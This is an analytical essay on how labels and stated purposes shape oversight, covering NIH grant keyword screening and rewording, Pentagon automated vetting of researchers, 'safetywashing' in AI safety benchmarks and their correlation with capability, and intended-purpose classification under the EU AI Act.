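In December 2025, after the first terminations, NIH made text screening a routine part of grant review. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *Putting Cures Out of Reach* (2026) describes guidance under which a text analysis tool scans applications, active grants and NIH's own research. Staff then classify each flagged project as acceptable, possibly modifiable or unacceptable. NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’* reports that the guidance paused new funding for flagged grants until someone had reviewed them.

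An NIH programme director gave an example in Government Executive's *Highly problematic for a thousand reasons* (2026). If the tool flags "diverse perspectives", staff must either write a justification for "diverse" or have the researcher use a synonym, such as "various perspectives". Using a synonym clears the flag without changing the research.

Jeremy Berg, a former NIH official, looked for signs of such rewording in public records. *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026* describes his method. He wrote it for the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against the administration's science policies. Most NIH grants run for several years, and researchers submit a progress report to receive each year's money. NIH normally approves 98–99% of these renewals, usually with the title unchanged. Berg compared the titles of grants funded in fiscal year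 2024 with their titles when renewed in 2025 and collected the words that had disappeared.

Berg started looking at renewals after a colleague mentioned that NIH had renewed a grant only after its title and abstract had changed. His results cover 777 renewals. Some changes were trivial, such as corrected typos, but in others researchers had removed specific words. R&D World names "equity" and "disparity" among the terms they avoided.

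The comparison is good evidence that researchers reworded grants, because each grant serves as its own control, but it is weaker evidence of how many did so. The 777 appear to be all the renewals whose titles changed in any way, including through typing errors, and Berg does not separately count those that lost a sensitive word. He also does not compare 2023 titles with 2024 titles, which would show how often such words disappeared before the screening began. Researchers who refused to change a title and lost their funding would not appear in his data.

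Readers also cannot tell from a title whether the research changed. A team that deletes "disparity" may still compare the same groups of patients, or it may have dropped the comparison. Officials have sometimes wanted the research itself to change. R&D World cites a report in *Science* that health department staff recommended adding genetic influences to a depression study in its fourth year. To find out whether more than the wording changed, someone would have to compare the old and new research plans or, better, ask the researchers and check what data they collect.

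BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a larger study, which analysed the abstracts of 17,701 newly awarded NIH grants. The researchers counted words from published lists, such as "racism", "gender", "women" and "disability". The rate at which these words appeared fell by 25% between January 2024 and June 2025.

The timing makes that fall hard to interpret. The sharpest drop, from 11.11 to 5.42 words per 1,000, came between October and November 2024. Donald Trump won the election that November but took office only in January, so the agencies' 2025 screens cannot have caused it. Some researchers or officials may have acted early, though NIH might also have awarded a different mix of grants that month. The main analysis compares different grants at different times, so it cannot separate rewording from a change in what NIH chose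 to fund. The study also compared 2024 and 2025 versions of the same grants, in 1,967 pairs, which removes that problem. Even then, a word count cannot show whether a project changed or only its description, and a fall in mentions of "women" may have little to do with diversity programmes.

The same uncertainty affects climate research. Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF grants mentioning "climate change" in the title or abstract fell 83%, from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. This is partly because NSF approved fewer climate grants and partly because researchers changed their emphasis. One researcher's example falls somewhere between changing the words and changing the research. A project that would earlier have been about how certain conditions cause a disease was presented as being about the disease and the conditions in which it acts.

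### What rewording does to a list

Suppose 100 of 1,000 grants concern a disfavoured topic, and 80 of those contain a listed word. Another 90 of the remaining 900 grants contain a listed word in an unrelated sense. The list flags 170 grants and catches 80% of those on the topic (its recall), but only 47% of the grants it flags are on the topic (its precision).

Now suppose the researchers on 60 of the 80 grants switch to synonyms and nobody else changes anything. The list then flags 110 grants, of which 20 are on the topic, so recall falls to 20% and precision to 18%. An official who sees only that the number of flags fell from 170 to 110 cannot tell whether researchers have stopped working on the topic or only changed their wording.

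NIH staff have helped weaken the agency's own keyword screening by telling researchers which words caused a problem and asking them to change the wording, so applicants learn how to pass next time. The agency has tried to keep the full list from its own programme officers, but some of them pooled the words that had caused trouble, and *Nature* then published 235 of the terms in June 2026. Authors can now upload a draft to *US keywords* and see every match highlighted before they submit it.

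Secrecy may also make researchers too cautious. Jenna Norton, an NIH programme officer and public critic of the screening, told R&D World that people who don't know where the line is will guess, then stay well back from it to be safe. If she is right, some researchers are dropping words that were never on the list, and the fall in diversity language overstates how much NIH would have flagged.

The list of flagged terms also changes. Norton said that the tool once flagged "African American" and "Hispanic American", and that officials later removed those terms and added others, such as "social determinants of health". An applicant who avoids the old terms may therefore still fail the screening. Norton advises researchers to write as they always have, partly because peer reviewers may not understand an application without its normal vocabulary. She also warns that if everyone avoids every suspect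 word, outsiders will no longer be able to find out what the agency is screening for.

Screening with a language model would make rewording harder without ending it, since authors can test a draft on a similar model.

### The government's reasons

In its petition to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice argued that every new administration changes its spending priorities and may end grants that no longer fit them. It pointed out that President Biden had favoured projects that advanced racial equity. Competitive programmes must also choose among applications, and NEH funds only about 900 of the 5,700 it receives each year. These points support the government's right to choose among topics, but they do not show whether a keyword search identifies those topics correctly.

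The courts have mostly sided with the researchers. In May 2026 an appeals court upheld the reinstatement of grants that agencies had ended under the DEI orders, but not of grants ended without explanation, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Backs Reinstating DEI Grants Nixed By Trump*. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal without giving reasons, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts*.

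NIH says it bases funding decisions on scientific merit, public health priorities, available money and federal requirements. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, denies that the agency has a banned-word list. When a programme officer told him at a 2026 meeting that staff were being asked to remove words from applications, he replied that this was against his orders.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "banned". According to Berg, NIH has confirmed that it built a tool to look for terms out of line with its priorities. A listed term triggers a review, and staff can sometimes justify keeping it, so the list is not an outright ban, though that distinction matters little to a researcher whose money is on hold. Several NIH employees also independently describe pressure to reword, and Berg's titles fit their accounts.

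### Automated vetting at the Pentagon

The Defense Department plans to screen academics for undisclosed ties to foreign adversaries, especially China. An inspector general's report of May 2025 found that two staff members were overseeing more than 27,000 academic research awards and had not thoroughly checked researchers' disclosures. Military Times reports that a Pentagon directive in January 2026 told the department's AI office to identify tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring". The directive also called for a common database of research grants.

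Software of this kind would presumably match names, employers, co-authors and funders as well as topic words. It can still mistake a mention for a relationship. A congressional committee that used AI in a 2025 report on Pentagon-funded work with China misidentified one paper as a US military project because the paper cited military-funded research. The committee also said a Wuhan laboratory had sponsored nine essays, but it had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money.

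Human investigators made the same mistakes under the China Initiative, a programme of the first Trump administration in which prosecutors charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent and later dropped nearly all the charges. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities says that investigators mistook co-authorship for direct contact and old affiliations for current ones. He warns that software trained on citation and employment records could reproduce those assumptions. Under the Pentagon's evolving rules, co-authorship with a scientist in China is not enough to deny funding.

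Missing information also limits screening. About 80% of the Air Force transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. Software can flag missing documents but cannot supply them. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, would let AI compare the organisations in a disclosure with a blacklist, but he notes that some harmful ties do not appear in machine-readable data.

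David Cattler, who led the agency that vets people for security clearances until September 2025, is more optimistic about automation. He says it can find patterns across more awards and alerts than people can follow, but insists that such tools should support human analysts, who must judge context and intent. The Pentagon likewise says its tools will "augment human expertise", though it will not disclose its criteria.

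That arrangement needs enough analysts. If software flagged only 5% of 27,000 awards, two people would have about 675 cases each, and many would require knowledge of Chinese institutions and sometimes of the Chinese language. When Military Times asked about hiring more staff, a Pentagon official pointed to the plan for automated vetting.

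## Research labelled as AI safety

Applicants to US agencies learned to avoid certain words, but some funders of AI research pay specifically for safety work, which gives applicants a reason to add the word "safety". A funder who relies on that word assumes the project will make AI systems less dangerous without making them much more capable. That assumption can be wrong even when the applicants are honest.

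"Safety" usually describes a project's aim. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, a project with this aim is still safety research even if it also makes models much more capable.

### How safety work can raise capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain how safety research can also advance general capabilities. Researchers turn a safety goal into a score and look for methods that raise it. One method might raise only that score, while another raises it by making the model more capable overall. Researchers using either method can truthfully report a safety improvement, but the second method has a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika call a "capabilities externality".

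A model trained to be truthful may give fewer false answers because it is more honest or because it knows more. Researchers may train a model on people's preferences in the hope of teaching it human values, but people also prefer cleverer answers, so the training can also improve the model's summaries and code.

It can be hard to predict which kind of method a project will produce. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe one such method that made an image classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, but they note that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models' overall performance.

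Extra capability isn't always bad for safety. A more capable model may have fewer accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

### The "Safetywashing" test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed measuring the overlap between safety and capability instead of arguing about it. The title is their term for passing off capability gains as safety progress. Their test has three steps:

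1. Run a set of models on several capability benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning). Rescale the results so that each benchmark has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

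In symbols, if B is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

capabilities correlation = corr(capability scores, safety scores)

The correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

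Four invented models show what the result means:

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 40% | 60% |
| B | −1 | 50% | 80% |
| C | 1 | 60% | 50% |
| D | 3 | 70% | 70% |

The models rank in the same order on the quiz as on capability, so the correlation is 1. In this example, the quiz result is always 55 plus 5 times the capability score, so the quiz adds nothing for anyone who already knows a model's capability score. A developer that replaces C with D can accurately announce a 10-point gain in truthfulness, but the rise in capability predicts the entire gain.

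Spearman's formula for rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For jailbreaks, the differences are −1, −2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 10. The correlation is 1 − 60/60, or 0, so the jailbreak test measures something that the capability score does not.

### Results in 2024

Ren and colleagues built the score from 12 capability benchmarks. They tested 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The score captured 71% of the variation in benchmark results among the chat models and 78% among the base models. These are some of the results for chat models:

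| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
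| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 |

The 12 capability benchmarks themselves had correlations of 0.62 to 0.90 with the score, so the first four rows look like ordinary capability tests. QuALITY is on the list because researchers used it to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. TruthfulQA also had a correlation of 0.83 with training computation, which suggests that a developer could score higher on it just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks overlap with capability in this way.

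Even two measures of the same property can differ in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. A funder who reads "we will improve calibration" cannot tell which measure the team will try to improve.

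WMDP scores have a correlation of −0.89 with capability, as strong as QuALITY's, so WMDP also mostly measures capability. But more capable models score lower, so no developer can use WMDP to present a more capable model as safer.

### What later work found

Later researchers have treated some of the 2024 "safety" benchmarks as capability tests. Ren and colleagues counted GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, among the safety benchmarks that correlate with capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, use GPQA as half of their capability measure. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models take dangerous actions, uses the Arena ranking to measure capability and finds a correlation of only about 0.10 with safety. This fits Ren and colleagues' tentative observation that tests of a model's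 knowledge correlate more closely with capability than tests of how it tends to behave.

The size of the correlations is less certain because it depends on which models researchers include. Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One measure was how often a model recognises harmless behaviour as harmless. Its correlation with a knowledge test was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. Had they tested only those nine, they could easily have dismissed the measure as a capability test.

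The 2024 results have the same weakness. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated with capability at −0.31 among chat models but −0.79 among base models. Eight of the 26 chat models came from a single family, Qwen1.5, so they were not independent. Even with 26 independent models, unrelated rankings would often correlate by up to about 0.39 in either direction by chance. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.40 low, so many of their low results may not differ from zero. The correlations around 0.8 are much too large to be due to chance.

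Safety benchmarks whose scores do not correlate with capability may still measure different things. Three of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues tested ranked the same 18 models in different orders. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the "Safetywashing" data and code to help choose nine benchmarks, and found that many of them, apart from the three on jailbreaks, had little correlation with one another.

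A benchmark can also be independent of capability and still provide little information about real harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% cover only risks defined in advance. About 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which count a trivial failure the same as a catastrophic one.

### Objections to the test

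A correlation across models does not show what a single project does. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability across models, but a team could raise one model's score by training it to stop repeating popular myths, without improving anything else. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing methods on a single model, but argue that researchers and companies tend to ignore such limits once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, BBQ, a bias test, includes a set of questions intended as a plain comprehension check, and Google DeepMind reported its results on them as a safety measure. Scores on those questions have a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

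That is a good reason to distrust a company's headline score, but it does not make the test suitable for judging individual projects. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a threshold. But a single project has no correlation across models. The fund could look up the correlation for the benchmark on which a project is meant to raise scores, but the project might still raise them by making the model more capable.

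Another objection is that a property can be worth having even if it improves with capability. A hospital benefits from a model that makes fewer false statements, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that ordinary progress will probably improve such properties, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain or get worse. They add that the same progress increases other dangers, as the WMDP result suggests. This is a sensible argument about where to spend safety money, though it is less convincing for a fault that could cause serious harm before better models arrive.

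Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report how strongly each benchmark correlates with capability, and that developers claim safety progress only when safety has improved more than capability alone would explain. Suppose a team retrains model C and its quiz result rises from 60% to 68%, while its capability score rises from 1 to 2. The capability gain alone would be expected to raise the quiz result to 65%, so the team can claim 3 of the 8 points as safety progress.

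### Sorting papers by motive

Some people who compile lists of safety research have used the authors' motives to decide what to include. One such list became part of RAFT, a set of real sorting tasks for testing language models. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the instructions for labelling a paper "TAI safety research". TAI stands for transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

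A paper qualifies only if concern about TAI directly motivated it, although it need not mention TAI. Labellers must exclude it if its authors would probably have written it without that concern. Judging motivation is "unfortunately, inherently subjective", according to the instructions. Motive is still the test because far too many papers are merely relevant to safety, and because some authors avoid mentioning TAI for appearances' sake. A paper must also contain substantial material on safety, "not just AI capabilities", but labellers do not have to ask whether the work made any model more capable.

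Alex and colleagues gave crowd workers these instructions and 50 labelled examples, and took the most common of five answers for each paper. The workers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.61. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, scored 0.66, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 0.34. A current model would probably do better, but its score would only measure agreement with the compilers' guesses about why people wrote their papers.

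Newer studies have the same difficulty. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), two language models sorted papers by motivation and agreed on 85% of them. Because most papers passed, the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.46, although another chance-corrected statistic was 0.79. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) compared a person's labels for 144 papers with those of two language models. Kappa was about 0.5 for "Machine Ethics & Safety" but above 0.7 for four of the other five topics.

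Screening by keyword avoids the need to guess at motives but can match far too many papers. The list in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) included "control", "evaluation" and "testing", and about half of the papers on language models and generative AI matched it.

Sorting by motive is reasonable for the RAFT list's original purpose of helping like-minded researchers find each other's work. It would be a poor basis for a grant decision or a legal ban, where the effect of the research matters more.

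### What an outsider would have to measure

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask authors to measure how much a method advances its safety goal and to assess whether anyone could use it to raise general capability. They also provide a questionnaire. In a sample answer for a set of text games that test moral behaviour, the researchers disclose that, to run their experiments, they sped up a widely used software library, which also helps capability research. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly recommends that every technical paper on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, include a short assessment of whether the technique makes misuse easier.

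An outsider could check such declarations by training two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one with the new method and one without, then testing both on capability benchmarks that the authors did not choose. The outsider would compare the safety gain with the gain that the change in capability predicts. The comparison should cover several models, since the adversarial training example suggests that a method's effect can vary across kinds of model. It should also include ordinary tasks outside the project's field, in case other developers could use the method there.

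Average scores would not be enough to support a safety claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that researchers have to provide evidence of what a system cannot be made to do, so the 0.1% of cases a model fails are more informative than a 99.9% score. An outside verifier would therefore have to search for failures, including with attacks the project's researchers had not tried.

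All of this requires access to the model and the training method, much as outside assessors need access to check a company's safety claims. It also cannot be done until the method exists, so a funder could pay for a small trial first and make the rest of the grant depend on the results.

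## Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, what a company must do before selling a product depends on how the product is described. The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and leaves most others with few duties. Most high-risk systems are classified that way because of their "intended purpose", which is stated by the provider (usually the company that developed the system).

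Article 3 defines an AI system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for it is the provider's own instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The idea comes from EU product safety law, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*.

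### From purpose to duties

The European Commission's *Article 6*, an official copy of the classification rule, gives two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift, or is itself a product such as a medical device, where product law already requires an outside assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

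The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it is accurate and secure.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Systems on the market by those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So no enforcement record yet shows how often providers misclassify their systems.

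The official interpretation is also provisional. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May and are not binding. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the software company Secure Privacy.

### One tool under two descriptions

Suppose a company sells software that scores texts by how well they match another text. An employer can give it a job advertisement and 500 CVs and get back a ranked list. The company could truthfully describe the software as "Ranks job applicants by their fit with a vacancy" or "Sorts documents by relevance to a text of your choice".

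The first description makes the tool high-risk because Annex III includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example.

Under the second description, the result depends on what else the provider has written. If the provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its use, the European Commission would treat its purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly feasible and reasonably foreseeable ones. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the tool ranking CVs.

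| The company's materials | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| "Ranks job applicants" | High-risk |
| "Sorts documents", with no limit on use | High-risk |
| "Sorts documents", with hiring excluded in the terms but CVs in the advertising | High-risk |
| "Sorts technical manuals", with hiring clearly excluded everywhere | Not high-risk |

The software is the same in all four rows, so the tool in the last row can rank applicants as well as the tool in the first. A narrow and consistent description helps the company, but a vague one does not. Similarly, a tool that assesses companies' creditworthiness is not high-risk as long as its maker does not intend it to assess people's personal finances.

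How the maker words the purpose matters less for products, because a component can also count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The maker may say its purpose is efficiency, but a fault could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning, so the system is high-risk. The Digital Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety functions such as convenience or performance, but keeps the rule about dangerous failures.

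### The exemption a provider may claim

A provider whose system has a purpose listed in Annex III can still decide that it is not high-risk. Under Article 6(3) the system must pose no significant risk of harm, and the provider has to show that it meets at least one of four conditions. The system must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
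- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- do preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers

The ranking company may be unable to use the exemption for preparatory work, even if a recruiter makes every decision. The European Commission rejects that exemption for a similar system that recommends candidates, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise notes that a system can be high-risk when a person formally decides but the output heavily influences who advances. Splitting the tool into a module that reads CVs and another that scores them would not change this, because the Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially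 influences decisions about individuals.

Even if the company won that argument, its system would still be high-risk, because an Annex III system that profiles people always is. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, and ranking applicants by suitability clearly fits. A new description of the system would make no difference, because the profiling rule applies if the system "performs" profiling, whereas the four conditions concern what the provider intends the system to do. But the rule covers only systems whose intended purpose is already in Annex III, so it does not apply to the tool sold for technical manuals.

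A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and give the document to national authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but the final Omnibus kept it in a shorter form. Providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. The public can still look up the stated purpose and the condition the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the condition is met.

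The database can also omit misclassified systems, because only providers who accept that their system falls within Annex III have to register an exemption. The company selling the manual-sorting tool claims that the tool falls outside Annex III, so the company has nothing to register.

### When the purpose changes

Suppose an employer buys the tool for technical manuals and uses it to rank CVs. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, warns that a company can become a provider this way by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, or by creating an agent to sift CVs. The law can therefore apply to a harmful use even when the seller described the product honestly.

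The seller stops being the provider of that particular system. Under the Omnibus, the seller must normally give the new provider technical documentation, information about known faults and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Excluding hiring can therefore keep the seller's own product out of the high-risk class and free the seller from having to help an employer who ignores the exclusion.

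The employer would then have to document and assess software it did not build, perhaps without the seller's cooperation. Full compliance would be hard, and it would be safer to stop using the tool on CVs. Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the change, and applicants often cannot tell which software sorted their applications.

### Research and development

Chapter I of the Act, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, contains two exclusions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

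The ranking company could therefore build its tool and try it on old applications without following the high-risk rules. It would lose the exclusion once it tested the tool on people applying for real jobs. Using the tool for its own hiring would also end the exclusion, because own use counts as putting a system into service.

The exclusion for scientific research relies on a system's stated purpose. The exclusion for pre-market research, testing and development relies mostly on whether events such as a sale or first use have happened, which outsiders can check more easily, at least when the product is public. Neither exclusion depends on what the system can do.

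### Who checks the provider

Even if the company openly sells its tool for ranking applicants, it does its own assessment, and no outsider has to test the tool before the sale. The company declares that the tool meets the requirements, adds the CE mark found on many European products, and registers the tool.

Some other systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can require one, and their providers may choose self-assessment if they have fully applied the official technical standards or specifications. Providers in the other seven areas assess themselves. For medical devices and other regulated products, the existing product law determines whether an outside body takes part.

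If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a provider wrongly exempted an Annex III system, it must evaluate the system and can order the provider to comply. It may learn of the problem from a complaint or from an employee, since EU whistleblower protection covers breaches of the Act.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If Google sold a recruitment tool built on its Gemini model, the AI Office would normally be responsible, whereas a start-up that built a similar tool on Gemini would usually answer to a national authority. The AI Office's authority over systems built on a developer's own model excludes some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure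 and regulated products.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office strong powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials may:

- demand information and documents
- enter business premises, copy records and question staff
- order a company to give access to a system and explain it
- order a company to keep relevant data
- appoint independent experts and auditors to help

The AI Office can use its general supervisory powers on its own initiative, before opening a formal investigation. It needs a court's permission for an inspection where national law requires it. A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. Where a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI Office is responsible for the tests and passes the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays.

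These powers would let officials check both accuracy and completeness. For example, they could compare the stated purpose with internal sales plans or run the manual-sorting tool on CVs. Running the tool would show only that it can rank applicants. Officials would need records or testimony to show that the company meant to sell it for hiring.

### General-purpose models

Large language models fit poorly into a system based on purpose because the same model can write a poem, debug software or rank job applicants. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) calls intended purpose an awkward concept for such AI, which has no single aim. The Act therefore regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and reserves the strictest duties for models with "systemic risk".

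A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), but the provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The provider must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and test the model, including by deliberately attacking it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models. It can also run its own evaluation of a model, with access to the source code if necessary, when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks.

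These rules apply to the model, but a chatbot built on it is a system, so its intended purpose still matters. If the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything, it would count as high-risk under the draft guidelines. The provider can avoid this by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials, which is one reason to expect longer usage policies.

### How consistently people classify systems

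There seems to be no published study in which several companies or lawyers classified the same systems under the final Act, so nobody knows how often they would agree. The closest evidence is about how hard people find the task. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees a web questionnaire, which each used to classify a system of their own. Eleven used it while researchers watched, and 67 used it alone.

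Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question about whether other EU product law requires an outside assessment. Ten people in the observed group answered a follow-up survey, and only half of them felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone. People with clearly defined systems were more confident than those whose systems had many functions or were still in development.

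Some participants also confused intended purpose with possible misuse. When Schnitzer and colleagues asked about banned practices, several participants considered what someone might do with the system, which often led to a wrong classification. The study does not give an overall error rate, and all participants worked for the same company, so other firms may do better or worse.

As another rough comparison, the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested automatic classification of generated scenarios. For high-risk systems, precision was 82% and recall was 88%, so the classifier missed about one in eight of them. The two lowest classes were much harder to tell apart, and the choice of keywords could put a scenario in either one. A real provider's description may also be incomplete, which a test on generated scenarios cannot measure.

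### The case for and against purpose-based rules

The best argument for judging AI by purpose is that harm often depends on use. A system that ranks items badly wastes an engineer's time when it sorts technical manuals, but it can keep someone from getting a job when it sorts applicants. If the law treated both uses alike, it would either burden harmless products or leave applicants unprotected.

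Companies also have a commercial reason to reveal their purpose. A researcher who replaces "diverse" with "various" in a grant application loses little, but a company that never mentions hiring will struggle to attract employers who want a hiring tool. Since sales material counts as evidence, the company takes a risk if it tells customers one thing and regulators another. This incentive is weaker for chatbots, because users can discover on their own that a chatbot will rank CVs.

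False statements can also lead to fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. Authorities can also fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the high-risk requirements. Large companies face the higher of the two limits and small ones the lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million for breaching its duties, but a start-up with €2 million could pay at most €60,000. The penalty for misleading information covers answers to an authority's request, so it deters little if the authority never asks. Authorities can also take a product off the market, which may worry a start-up more than the fine.

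Critics can fairly object that the list of high-risk uses comes from a general judgement about each use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) attributes the risk classes to an abstract assessment by EU lawmakers and the Commission. Two recruitment tools can belong to the same class even if one is far more biased. A dangerous new use can stay outside the list until the Commission adds it. Since most providers classify and assess their own systems, the result depends heavily on their honesty and legal skill.

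A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 uses both purpose and capability to restrict AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce such material. It also may not sell a system whose design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. A false statement of purpose is no defence, because an authority can test what the system produces.

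This approach suits material that is almost never lawful to produce. It would be much harder to apply to recruitment, because nearly any capable language model can rank CVs, and the ability to compare texts also has many harmless uses.

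## Stated end users in the Supermicro export case

US export control relies more on what a buyer says about who will use the goods, where and for what, whereas the EU's AI Act relies mainly on what a seller says a product is for. In a case that became public in March 2026, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia acted as a front for customers in China, buying about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers that were supposedly for itself. They also allege that the people behind the scheme set out non-working replicas for inspectors.

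### Who names the user and who checks

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, classifies sensitive goods by their technical characteristics, so an exporter can't get a chip off the control list just by describing it differently. But the requirements for each class also depend on the destination, the end user and the end use, according to a Department of Justice court filing. The end user is whoever will use the goods, not the dealers and shippers who handle them on the way. An older Department of Justice filing describes BIS Form 711, on which exporters, shippers or freight forwarders had to identify the end user and end use.

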